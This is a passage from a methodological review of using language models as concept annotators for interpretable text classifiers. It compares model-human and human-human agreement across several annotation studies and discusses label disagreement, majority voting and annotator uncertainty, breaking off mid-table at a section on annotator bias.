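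GPT-3.5, already dated in 2024, scored the texts. For each text, it chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and only "strongly agree" counted as a match. Two members of the research team answered the same questions about 100 political social media posts for each of four concepts. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators.

| Concept | The two people | GPT-3.5 and person 1 | GPT-3.5 and person 2 |
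|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates for a cause or issue | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Relates to an event | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Mentions political parties' positions or actions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Emphasises working towards a just future | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Overall, as reported | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.645 |

Overall, GPT-3.5 agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. (The overall figures for GPT-3.5 are averages of the four rows. The same average for the two people would be 0.62, not 0.64, which makes little difference.) But GPT-3.5 agreed with each person more than they agreed with each other on advocacy, and clearly less on social justice. An analyst who relied on the overall figure would trust the social justice labels too much.

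The kappas also don't show that most disagreements were over posts that only the person marked as matches. On these posts, Lam and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.90, an F1 of 0.68 and a precision of 0.95, which is the share of GPT-3.5's matches that the person also marked. These figures imply that, out of 100 posts, GPT-3.5 and the person both marked about 11 as matches, the person alone marked about nine more, and GPT-3.5 alone marked fewer than one. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over four concepts as if they described a single one, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 missed nearly half of the matches that the person found. That seems to conflict with the paper's remark that LLooM was generally more likely than people to mark a post as a match.

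Lam and colleagues also examined individual disagreements. One post thanked the Pennsylvania Democrats who had organised, knocked on doors and voted. GPT-3.5 counted it as advocacy and the person did not, since it supports a cause without arguing for one. In another, a politician promised to secure resources for Head Start, an American programme that prepares children from low-income families for school. The person counted this as advocacy and GPT-3.5 did not, perhaps because it failed to connect the programme's name with a cause. A newer model would probably not make the second mistake, but better knowledge would not settle the first disagreement, which is about what counts as advocacy.

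These kappas may not hold for other annotators or datasets. The two people belonged to the team that built LLooM, so they may have shared an understanding of the concepts that outsiders lack. LLooM also performed best on the political posts. On toxic comments, research abstracts and statements about the impact of AI research, where only one person checked the labels, the average F1 was between 0.53 and 0.61.

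### Adjectives and probabilities

Some bottleneck classifiers use scores that are harder to compare with human labels. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* uses adjectives as concepts for hate speech. It asks a small Llama model whether an adjective describes a text, and the score is the probability that the reply begins with "yes". The advantage is that the same text always gets the same score, whereas a written answer may change from one run to the next.

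A score of 0.7 for "hostile" means that the model would begin its reply with "yes" 70 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of people would call the text hostile, or that the text is fairly but not extremely hostile. To compare such scores with human judgements, researchers could choose a cut-off and treat scores above it as a "yes". They could also ask many people about each text and check whether the share who say "yes" rises with the score.

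Social scientists chose the adjectives, which is a good reason to trust the vocabulary but doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The paper also reports an average macro-F1 of 0.69 for the final labels on five datasets, and better results than earlier work on four of them. These results are only indirect evidence about the concept scores, because a score for "hostile" that mostly reflected swearing could still help identify hate speech.

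### Four kinds of annotator on the same reviews

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers, students, an expert and a language model on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Annotators marked which of five concepts each sentence evaluated (food, service, ambience, price or the general impression) and whether each evaluation was positive, negative or neutral. In a harder version of the task, they also marked the exact phrase that named the target, such as "beer".

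Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each sentence, and most of them had little or no experience of such work. Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from 2025, labelled every sentence five times, with 30 labelled examples in its prompt and a different random seed each time. For the crowdworkers, the students and the model, the final label was the majority vote. The expert, a PhD student who had helped to build the original dataset, reviewed and corrected its existing labels. Two experienced annotators independently labelled a separate test set of 924 sentences and then resolved their differences to produce the study's reference labels.

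The agreement figures are micro-F1, which applies the F1 formula, 2a/(2a + b + c), to all the labels together. The number of labels that both annotators gave is a, and the numbers that only the first or only the second gave are b and c. If both annotators leave a concept such as price blank, their agreement does not raise the score. When labels are often "unknown", a micro-F1 of 87 per cent is therefore harder to reach than an exact match of 87 per cent.

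| Agreement within each group (micro-F1) | Concept and sentiment | Concept, sentiment and exact phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Two experienced annotators (test set) | 87.2% | 72.2% |
| Crowdworkers | 79.0% | 32.4% |
| Students | 63.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, five runs | 97.2% | 90.2% |

Gemma's figures, which look the best, measure only its agreement with itself. If it mislabelled the same kind of sentence in the same way every time, it would still score 100 per cent. Donhauser and colleagues likewise warn that high agreement need not mean high quality.

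The students' 63.4 per cent is misleading for a different reason. Two students misunderstood the guidelines and marked every concept that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. For a sentence that only praises the food, such a student gives one correct label and four wrong ones, so the F1 with a student who labels it correctly is 2·1/(2·1 + 4) = 0.33. If the other two students agree perfectly, the average over the three pairs is (1 + 0.33 + 0.33)/3 = 0.56. Agreement was close to this in two of the five batches, at 51 and 52 per cent. In the other three it was between 82 and 85 per cent, slightly higher than the crowdworkers' overall figure.

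The majority vote removed nearly all of these mistakes, because the other two students outvoted the one who had misunderstood. The students' final labels included 61 neutral labels, compared with the expert's 56. Low agreement within a group therefore doesn't always mean that its combined labels are poor, and it is worth checking whether one person caused the disagreement.

Donhauser and colleagues also ran a better test of Gemma, which they present as a test of classifiers. They gave Gemma 50 of the expert's labelled sentences in the prompt and had it label the 924 test sentences. Its micro-F1 against the reference labels was 86.3 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent between the two experienced annotators on the same sentences. With exact phrases, the figures were 63.4 and 72.2 per cent.

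For concept and sentiment, Gemma was almost as close to the reference labels as the two annotators were to each other. This comparison slightly favours Gemma, because the annotators' agreement of 87.2 per cent was measured before they discussed their differences. Discussion removes slips, so a third expert would probably match the final labels somewhat better than that. Gemma was clearly worse on exact phrases, but most bottleneck classifiers don't need them.

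Donhauser and colleagues also trained classifiers on each group's labels and tested them on the reference labels. For predicting concept and sentiment, the source of the training labels made little difference. A fine-tuned Llama model scored 86.4 per cent when trained on the expert's labels, 85.7 on the students', 85.6 on the crowdworkers' and 84.9 on Gemma's. Donhauser and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as reliable, but they found only isolated significant differences on this task. The gap was wider when the classifiers also had to find phrases, with scores of 71.5 per cent for the expert's labels and 66.2 for Gemma's.

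The price difference was larger. Donhauser and colleagues paid about £0.41 for three crowdworkers to label a sentence, and they estimate that a model on their own hardware costs at most a quarter of a US cent. They could not rule out that some of the students and crowdworkers had secretly used language models. If so, the human labels were less independent of machine labels than they seem.

### A difficult theory and a single expert

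In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) studied the language of evaluation in TED talks. This is much harder to label than restaurant reviews, whose writers usually say what they are judging and whether they liked it. The study used Appraisal theory, which divides evaluations into Affect (feelings), Judgement (assessments of people's behaviour or character) and Appreciation (assessments of things and events).

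Twenty-four linguistics students practised the theory for a semester and then labelled 22 talks sentence by sentence, with two students on each talk. They discussed difficult examples in class but did not go through their disagreements in pairs. A senior researcher experienced in the theory labelled a sample of 440 sentences, and the paper treats these labels as correct. Three open models also labelled sentences. The table shows average Krippendorff's alpha.

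| Label | Students with each other | Students and researcher | Qwen and researcher | Llama and researcher | Mistral and researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All of these figures are low. The students disagreed, for example, about the sentence "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One labelled it Judgement, probably because "weird" often describes people. The other labelled it Appreciation because the speaker is assessing a period of time. The guidelines also did not specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, and many sentences do both.

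Imamovic and colleagues conclude that the models agreed with the senior researcher better than the students did. The table doesn't quite show this, because its column for students and researcher measures agreement among all three people, including between the two students. If the three-way alpha is roughly the average of the alphas for the three pairs, two of which include the researcher, then the alpha between a student and the researcher was about 0.26 for Affect, 0.15 for Judgement and 0.28 for Appreciation. Every model had a higher alpha with the researcher, although only slightly for Appreciation, so the conclusion probably holds.

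However, Imamovic and colleagues tried three prompts on Qwen and kept the one that best reproduced the researcher's labels on a separate sample. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 depending on the prompt. The students had no such chance to adapt to the researcher's habits, so the models had some advantage.

The models also often mislabelled Judgement as Affect. They correctly labelled 84 to 90 per cent of the sentences that the researcher had labelled as Affect, but only 16 to 22 per cent of those labelled as Judgement. If a classifier used these labels as concepts, its explanations would often cite the speaker's feelings when the speaker was criticising someone's conduct.

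The paper overstates the models' performance by describing it as comparable to a senior researcher's. Only one senior researcher took part, so nobody knows how well two would agree. The models' alphas with that researcher are between 0.23 and 0.47 for the three categories, well below the level at which researchers normally rely on labels. The paper says that neither the human nor the machine labels are reliable enough to train a classifier.

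### Labels from finance, law and biomedicine

For some concepts, the relevant comparison is with professionals. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 200 examples from each of five expert-labeled datasets. The models received the same kind of written guidelines as the experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that reasons at length before answering, was the strongest on average.

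Tseng and colleagues report plain accuracy, which is hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of labels. The last column of the table gives a rough kappa, assuming that the experts used every label equally often, so that chance agreement is one divided by the number of labels. The experts probably used some labels more than others, in which case the true kappas would usually be lower.

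| What the annotator identifies | Number of labels | Accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rough kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 86.5% | 0.86 |
| Role of a passage in a COVID-19 abstract | 5 | 84.5% | 0.81 |
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 73.0% | 0.72 |
| Whether a sentence on monetary policy signals tightening, easing or neither | 3 | 74.0% | 0.61 |
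| Function of a section in a legal decision | 7 | 46.5% | 0.38 |

The best and worst results are both in law, so specialist vocabulary is evidently not the main obstacle. Contract clauses were probably easier to label because they tend to use standard wording, whereas the function of a section in a court's decision depends on the argument around it, and the model saw only a short excerpt. The monetary policy task most resembles a typical concept label, but its result of 74 per cent comes from 200 examples and could easily be six points too high or too low.

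Extra reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy. When the four older models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as GPT-4 does in a Text Bottleneck Model, their average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, the two models built for long reasoning, were often a few points better than the rest, but only two of the twenty comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

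Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss the examples they disagreed on. Accuracy improved, and after two rounds the Fleiss' kappa among the models was nearly perfect on all five datasets, including the legal decisions, where no model alone had got even half of the labels right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong, while the other models often yielded. Agreement among models, like agreement among Gemma's repeated runs, is not evidence of agreement with people.

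The paper concludes that there is a notable gap between language models and human experts. That is plausible for the models it tested, which are now several generations old, but the study's design cannot establish it. The reference labels are consensus labels from experts, so the comparison in effect gives experts a score of 100 per cent. A lawyer labelling the same court decisions alone would also mislabel some of them, and the paper does not measure how many.

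### The results side by side

The next table puts each model's agreement with people beside the best available figure for agreement between people.

| Study | Concepts | Human reference | Model | Model-human agreement | Human-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | Restaurant reviews | Majority of students | GPT-4 (2023) | Median exact match 89.3% | Not reported |
| Ludan and colleagues | News articles | Majority of students | GPT-4 (2023) | Median exact match 54.9% | Not reported |
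| Lam and colleagues | Political posts | Each of two researchers | GPT-3.5 | Kappa 0.63 and 0.645 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Donhauser and colleagues | German restaurant reviews | Reconciled labels of two experienced annotators | Gemma 3 27B | Micro-F1 86.3% | Micro-F1 87.2% |
| Imamovic and colleagues | Affect, Judgement and Appreciation in TED talks | One senior researcher | Qwen, Llama and Mistral | Alpha 0.23 to 0.47 | Alpha 0.19 to 0.23 (students) |
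| Tseng and colleagues | Finance, law and biomedicine | Expert consensus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Accuracy 46.5% to 86.5% | Not reported |

Only the rows for political posts and German restaurant reviews use the same texts and the same statistic for both comparisons. In those two rows, the model came within about a point of the human figure. The row for TED talks compares the models' agreement with an expert to the agreement between two students. The models' figure is higher, but the students agreed so little that this is weak evidence that models do better than people.

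Figures from different rows are not comparable either. Exact match, the measure behind the 89.3 per cent figure, gives full credit when both sides answer "not applicable", while micro-F1 gives none. A kappa of 0.64 for political posts could reflect better or worse labelling than a micro-F1 of 86.3 per cent for restaurants. The table also cannot show progress over time, because the newer models were tested on different and often harder tasks.

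The difference between kinds of concept is better supported, because it also appears within single studies that used one model and one method throughout. GPT-4 did far better on restaurants than on news, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better on contract clauses than on court decisions. Performance also varied with sentiment. In the German reviews, positive opinions were the easiest for classifiers to predict and neutral ones the hardest, especially for ambience, where neutral examples were scarce.

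Models do badly on two kinds of concepts, which call for different responses. Experts reached a consensus on the court decisions, so a better model, or one given a longer excerpt, could find the agreed answer. For Judgement in TED talks, trained students hardly agreed with one another, and a model that matched the senior researcher perfectly would have learned one person's reading of sentences that other careful readers understand differently.

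## What does agreement mean when people themselves disagree?

When two people label a text differently, a model that agrees with one must disagree with the other. Whether that disagreement is an error depends on why the people disagreed.

People sometimes disagree because the text is unclear. One review in CEBaB reads, in full, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three crowdworkers labelled the ambiance negative and two answered "can't tell". Both answers are sensible because the reviewer doesn't say what went wrong.

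Sometimes the codebook is incomplete. In a speech to the United Nations, the Maldives said that climate change threatened the survival of its people and the existence of the country. A codebook for the concept "climate security" listed "existential harm" as a borderline case but didn't specify how to label it. Although the speech was clear, the annotators had to invent a rule for deciding whether it presented climate change as a security threat.

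In other cases, readers disagree because they bring different values or experience to a text. A joke about immigrants may seem hostile to one reader and harmless to another, depending on whether they have been the target of such jokes. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats such disagreement as normal, since people's backgrounds and life experiences shape how they read a post.

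People also make slips. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the variation in labels into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's bias, situational noise, and what they call relational alignment (roughly, how a particular annotator relates to a particular text). These causes overlap in practice, but they need different remedies. A better rule should settle how to label the climate speech. It won't help explain what went wrong at Shorebreak, and it can settle the joke's label only by choosing one reader's view over another's.

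### Fourteen concepts from political science

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested whether people and models have trouble with the same texts. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts for each concept. The three researchers, all PhD students with training in political science, labelled every text themselves, without a practice round or discussion. Thirteen language models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

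The table shows how well the three people agreed with one another.

| Concept | Texts | Krippendorff's alpha | Average agreement between two coders | Texts that split the coders (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Campaign messages from an experiment | 0.869 | 98.7% | 2 |
| Taxes as a cost of climate action | Survey answers | 0.745 | 93.3% | 10 |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.734 | 88.0% | 18 |
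| Finance | Summaries of EU legislation | 0.639 | 86.0% | 21 |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.460 | 84.7% | 23 |
| Climate security | UN speeches | 0.431 | 87.3% | 19 |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters | 0.411 | 72.0% | 42 |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state-media videos | 0.392 | 88.7% | 17 |
| Fund allocation | Indian village meetings | 0.382 | 85.3% | 22 |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with diplomats | 0.372 | 90.0% | 15 |
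| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.363 | 75.3% | 37 |
| Adversary's domestic politics | Cold War policy documents | 0.266 | 64.0% | 54 |
| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.224 | 70.0% | 45 |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.022 | 53.3% | 70 |

The last column can be calculated from the agreement figures. When three people disagree on a yes-or-no question, they split two to one, so two of the three pairs disagree. The coders split on 70 texts for emotive rhetoric, compared with about 75 if each had answered by tossing a coin.

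One of those speeches praises a colleague who "has a distinguished record" of campaigning for local health care. The codebook defines emotive rhetoric as language that elicits an emotional response beyond the literal policy content. Some readers will take the compliment as warm and others as mere parliamentary courtesy, so the disagreement probably comes from both the codebook and the readers.

The models agreed more with people on the concepts where people agreed more with one another. For the seven concepts with the highest human alphas, the coders' alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. For the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

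Models agreed with people better than people agreed with one another, probably in part because a consistent annotator can agree with each of several inconsistent people more often than they agree among themselves. The way Nakamura and colleagues grouped the concepts also exaggerates the effect. They sorted concepts by the coders' own alphas, so any concept on which the coders happened to agree poorly was more likely to land in the lower group.

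### The texts that divide people

To find out where the models disagreed with people, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each model with the coder they had set aside. For the more reliable concepts, agreement averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. For the less reliable concepts, it averaged 0.81 and 0.65.

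If a text splits the coders two to one, the remaining two can disagree only when the person set aside belongs to the majority. The 0.66 is therefore roughly how often a model chose the majority label on texts that split the coders, compared with 0.50 for random answers. The "clear" texts also include some on which the person set aside was the lone dissenter. By the counts in the table, a coder would match the other two on about 92 per cent of clear texts for the more reliable concepts and 81 per cent for the rest, so the models came close to the highest scores that a person reached.

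The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that split the coders. Two models picked at random gave different labels to about 25 per cent of these texts, compared with about 8 per cent of those on which the coders were unanimous. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies partly in the texts and codebooks. But two models usually agreed even when people didn't, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a text is clear.

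Repeated runs of a single model are even less informative. When Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times, GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer at least once on 41 per cent of the texts that careful readers disagreed about and 11 per cent of the others. Gemma 3 27B, which also gave very consistent answers on German restaurant reviews, changed its answer on only 2 per cent of the disputed texts and 1 per cent of the others.

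Even experts disagreed more often on texts that divided the models. Two political scientists who work on climate security and three who work on fiscal policy each labelled 20 texts for their topic. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on the first half and 60 per cent on the second. The drop is large, though there were only ten texts of each kind per concept.

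General features of the writing were poor predictors of disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested six, including length, rare words, negation and hedges such as "perhaps". Only length was statistically significantly linked to disagreement among people, and none of the six was linked in this way to disagreement among models. Their plausible explanation is that a text is usually ambiguous in relation to a particular rule. The Maldives speech, for example, would be easy to label if the question were whether it mentioned climate change.

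### A clearer codebook

If an incomplete codebook causes disagreement, a better one should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the Cold War documents, where annotators had to decide whether a text was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and political resolve or about military matters. One of the three annotators wrote a more detailed codebook, and all the annotators labelled the same 100 texts again. Alpha among them rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the annotators, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

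The coders' improvement is hard to interpret, because they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new rules. The crowdworkers provide a cleaner test, because different people, assigned at random, used the old and new codebooks on the same 20 texts. Alpha among them rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their raw agreement with the three coders rose only from 60 to 66 per cent, which could be due to chance.

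It is also unclear what made the new codebook better. Nakamura and colleagues credit clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But in the two versions they print, the definition and rules are nearly identical, and the guidance for mixed cases still says that such cases may be hard to code. The obvious addition is four sample texts, two military and two political. Unless they printed the wrong version, these examples probably account for most of the improvement.

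### Are models and people equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models are "observationally equivalent" as annotators, and that annotation quality gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. Their results support the narrower claim that recent models agree with careful but untrained readers about as well as those readers agree with one another.

The human coders' lack of training matters most. Practice and discussion would probably have raised the human alphas. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably do better, but they left training out because models would not have had the same benefit. A research team deciding whether to replace its trained coders, however, needs to know how models compare with trained coders.

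It also matters that the coders were the authors, though perhaps less than it first appears. They had an interest in the result, and they drafted the codebooks with GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. On the other hand, their labels differed from those in three of the original studies no more than they differed from one another's. They also repeated the comparison with three codebooks that other researchers had written:

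| Task | Original coders with one another (alpha) | Best-known models with the original labels (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic policy, social policy or neither | 0.45 | About 0.44 (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Nostalgic rhetoric | 0.56 | 0.54 (GPT-5.5) and 0.57 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Twelve kinds of political violence | Not available | 0.64 (GPT-5.5) and 0.67 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

On political violence, the three authors scored only 0.46 against the original labels, well below the two models. These results are the best support for the claim of equivalence, because the first two rows don't depend on the authors' own labelling. Weaker models did not always do as well.

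With samples of only 100 texts, a single label can noticeably change alpha for a rare concept. One more stray "yes" would lower alpha for negative campaigning from 0.87 to about 0.81. The averages over 14 concepts are steadier, but finding no clear difference in a small sample doesn't rule one out.

Two annotators can agree with people equally often without being interchangeable. Suppose that 20 of 100 texts are contested, and that people say "yes" to half of them more or less at random. Two people will agree on about ten of the 20. A model that always says "no" to contested texts will also agree with each person on about ten. The model's agreement rate matches a person's, but it says "yes" to about ten fewer texts than a person would.

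The comparison with crowdworkers is clearer. Each of the 165 American crowdworkers labelled 20 texts for one concept, with at least ten people per concept. Half of the texts were among the hardest for the models, so all the figures are lower than before. The crowdworkers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.199, compared with 0.329 for the models on the same texts, and the models agreed more closely with the coders on 11 of the 14 concepts. The crowdworkers had the same codebooks, but the median participant finished the survey in under 13 minutes. Quick crowdsourced labels are a poor standard for judging a model on a difficult concept.

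### What a majority vote leaves out

Most datasets give each text one reference label, usually by majority vote. This makes models look better. When Nakamura and colleagues used the majority label of the three coders instead of individual coders' labels, the models' alpha rose by 0.08 on average. Taking a majority vote among the models instead raised it by 0.07. Some of the gain comes from removing careless errors, but the vote also removes defensible minority readings, and the final label doesn't show which it removed. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) calls the resulting data artificial because it hides the ambiguity of the original texts.

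In CEBaB, five workers chose among three possible labels, so a text lacks a majority label for a concept only if the votes split two, two and one. This happened for 667 of about 46,700 concept labels. Abraham and colleagues kept these texts and their related rewrites in the training set, so none of them are in the test set.

A dataset that excludes texts without a majority label can still contain texts with a bare majority, which are almost as ambiguous. When five workers label a text, two of the ten possible pairs agree if the votes split two, two and one, and three pairs agree if they split three, one and one. Yet the text with the three-vote majority gets an ordinary reference label, and a model that gives either of the minority answers is marked wrong.

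The dataset also contains a counterpart to the Shorebreak review, "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three workers answered "can't tell" about the ambiance, one said positive, and one said negative, presumably by mistake. The reference label is "unknown", while the label for "We hated our afternoon" is "negative". The two sentences reveal equally little about the ambiance, so an annotator who treated them consistently would disagree with one of the reference labels.

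Narrow majorities are also unstable. Suppose that 60 per cent of all possible readers would call the service in some review negative and 40 per cent positive. A panel of five would have a positive majority about 32 per cent of the time, and a panel of 15 about 21 per cent of the time. Part of a model's measured error on such texts therefore depends only on who was on the panel.

The alternative is to keep the whole spread of labels. For the review with average food and terrible service, the five food labels split three-one-one. The usual food score is −1, but the average of the five labels is −0.4. With the invented weights from the lobster example, using −0.4 raises the predicted rating from 1.6 stars to 2.1. The workers who rated this review gave it 2.4 stars on average, so averaging the labels happens to give a slightly better prediction in this case.

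An average still gives the same score, 0, to a review that nobody can judge and to one that half the readers find positive and half negative. Keeping the share of votes for each label, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, preserves the difference, but the prediction layer then needs a weight for each label instead of one for each concept.

### Should a text have one correct label?

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that disagreement between annotators usually shouldn't be treated as error. They asked crowdworkers to name the relation between two highlighted terms in medical sentences. One sentence says that DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader who thinks about why the shortage mattered will say the sentence expresses the idea that antibiotics treat typhus, and a more literal reader will say it doesn't. The crowdworkers disagreed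 about this sentence but not about one that plainly calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement carries information about the sentence, and they record how many workers chose each relation.

They also warn against assuming that stricter guidelines solve the problem. One set of guidelines for news texts told annotators to assume that geographic relations don't change, so they had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving the city to escape its chaos. Annotators could all apply the rule consistently and still be wrong. Similarly, the rise in alpha from 0.27 to 0.64 for the Cold War documents shows that people could follow the new codebook more consistently, but not that it captures political content any better.

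Using experts didn't solve the problem either. In the medical task, experts agreed with each other on only 30 per cent of the sentences, and their overall accuracy was 79 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the crowd. Experts tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence didn't express them. A language model with a lot of background knowledge might easily do the same.

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that disagreement, subjectivity and multiple plausible answers affect the data and how models are trained and evaluated, and that researchers should stop treating all of this variation as noise. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, call this habit a "consensus trap".

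"Rude waiter" is a complaint about the service, and someone who labels it positive has made a mistake. Aroyo and Welty therefore go too far when they say that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their own method depends on some labels being wrong, since they use patterns of disagreement to identify careless workers. Preserving the "neutral" labels of the two students who misread the German guidelines, for example, would have helped nobody. The method is also expensive, because Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels settled down only at about 15 workers per sentence, three times as many as CEBaB used.

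Concept bottleneck models are another reason to prefer a single label, because their explanations are useful only if a concept means the same thing in every prediction. If some annotators count a slow kitchen as part of "service" and others don't, nobody can tell what a low service score refers to, and a user who corrects the score may be using a different definition from the one behind the training labels.

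Researchers can resolve much of this dispute by deciding what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, as in a survey. A company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its policy on hateful posts, while a researcher needs descriptive labels to learn which posts people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues advise choosing one approach openly and documenting the choice.

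Most concepts in text classifiers are prescriptive, even if nobody has said so. A codebook entry for "Build Quality" with a response guide defines what annotators should count. When annotators disagree about such a concept, the entry or the annotator usually needs attention, and a single label is a reasonable goal. If a concept such as "hostile" or "emotive" is meant to describe how readers react, the thing to measure is the share of readers who react that way, and one model's answer is a poor substitute for it. A concept can also fall between these two kinds, and Chew and colleagues offer a statistical diagnostic for whether a shared truth or individual truths fit a given task better.

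### When the person correcting the classifier is unsure

Uncertainty also matters after training, when someone corrects a concept score. In the lobster example, the user knew the service was good and changed the score from −1 to +1. A user who is only fairly sure might prefer to enter +0.4.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied uncertain concept labels in image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to text. They used chest x-rays, bird photographs and an artificial task in which a classifier adds up handwritten digits. Each concept was scored as a probability, and a simulated user replaced some of the classifier's scores with values of varying certainty. Classifiers trained only on definite labels improved a great deal after definite corrections but much less after uncertain ones, even when they already identified the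 concepts accurately.

Training on uncertain concept labels made the classifiers more robust, but too much uncertainty did harm. Realistic values were also difficult to collect. In the standard bird dataset, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and anyone using those labels has to decide what probability each word stands for. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels in which people gave probabilities directly.

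A score of 0.6 could be the probability given by one user who is 60 per cent sure, or the share of votes from five confident readers who split three to two. More evidence might help the user decide but might not change any of the readers' minds. A classifier that treats the two scores alike can still predict well, but its explanation should not describe disagreement among readers as doubt.

### Concepts that are hard to put into words

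Every remedy that relies on a better codebook assumes that words can convey the concept. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tests this assumption with pairs of models. One model labels texts according to a prompt such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" The other is given only the texts and labels, and writes a prompt that could have produced them. The new prompt is then run on fresh texts. If the labels match those from the original prompt, the new prompt conveys the concept.

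They did this for 1,270 concepts from areas such as humour, creative writing, peer review and news, using 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters, and looked at how the results changed with the models' ability. For 321 concepts, transmission reached the level that the best models achieved with simple mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For 884, it was still improving among the strongest models. For the remaining 65, it stopped improving before it reached that level. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, didn't reach that level on any of the 65 either. Showing the receiving model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help.

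Spangher and colleagues link the 65 concepts to identity and social groups. "Comic voice" is one example, and others depend on a community's in-jokes or on who is speaking to whom. Only 23 per cent of the 65 fell into the identity and social group category, though that is a higher share than among the other concepts.

Concepts that are difficult for models are not necessarily difficult for people. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those 37 (76 per cent). Coders agreed on parody with an alpha of 0.82 and on personal self-disclosure with a kappa of 0.88. But among 679 concepts that models could convey or were getting better at conveying, people agreed poorly on 53 per cent, including how funny a joke is (alpha of 0.12).

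The comparison is rough. A language-model agent searched for the human studies, which used different texts and sometimes different media. The parody figure comes from television scenes, and one figure for the target of satire comes from memes, which include images. Some concepts may also be in the wrong group, because 163 of the 1,270 had less than a 60 per cent chance of staying in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

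The test also doesn't fully measure understanding. Because it uses no human labels, two models can do well by sharing a simple but wrong rule. If both treated every joke with an exclamation mark as funny, the rule would pass easily from one to the other and their labels would agree almost perfectly, but the labels wouldn't show which jokes make people laugh.

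## What systematic biases do model and human annotators bring?

A bias is an error whose likelihood depends on the text, its writer or the annotator. For example, an annotator who labels every joke with an exclamation mark as funny will mislabel the unfunny jokes that have one. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, is equally likely on any text.

Agreement statistics can't be used to distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose 1,000 posts have known correct labels for the concept "hostile", and 200 of them are in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Annotator A mislabels 10% of posts, whatever the dialect. Annotator B labels the other 800 posts perfectly but doesn't understand the dialect, so guesses at random on those 200. Both annotators mislabel about 100 posts, but all of B's errors are on posts in African American English.

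| Posts | Number | A says "hostile" | B says "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
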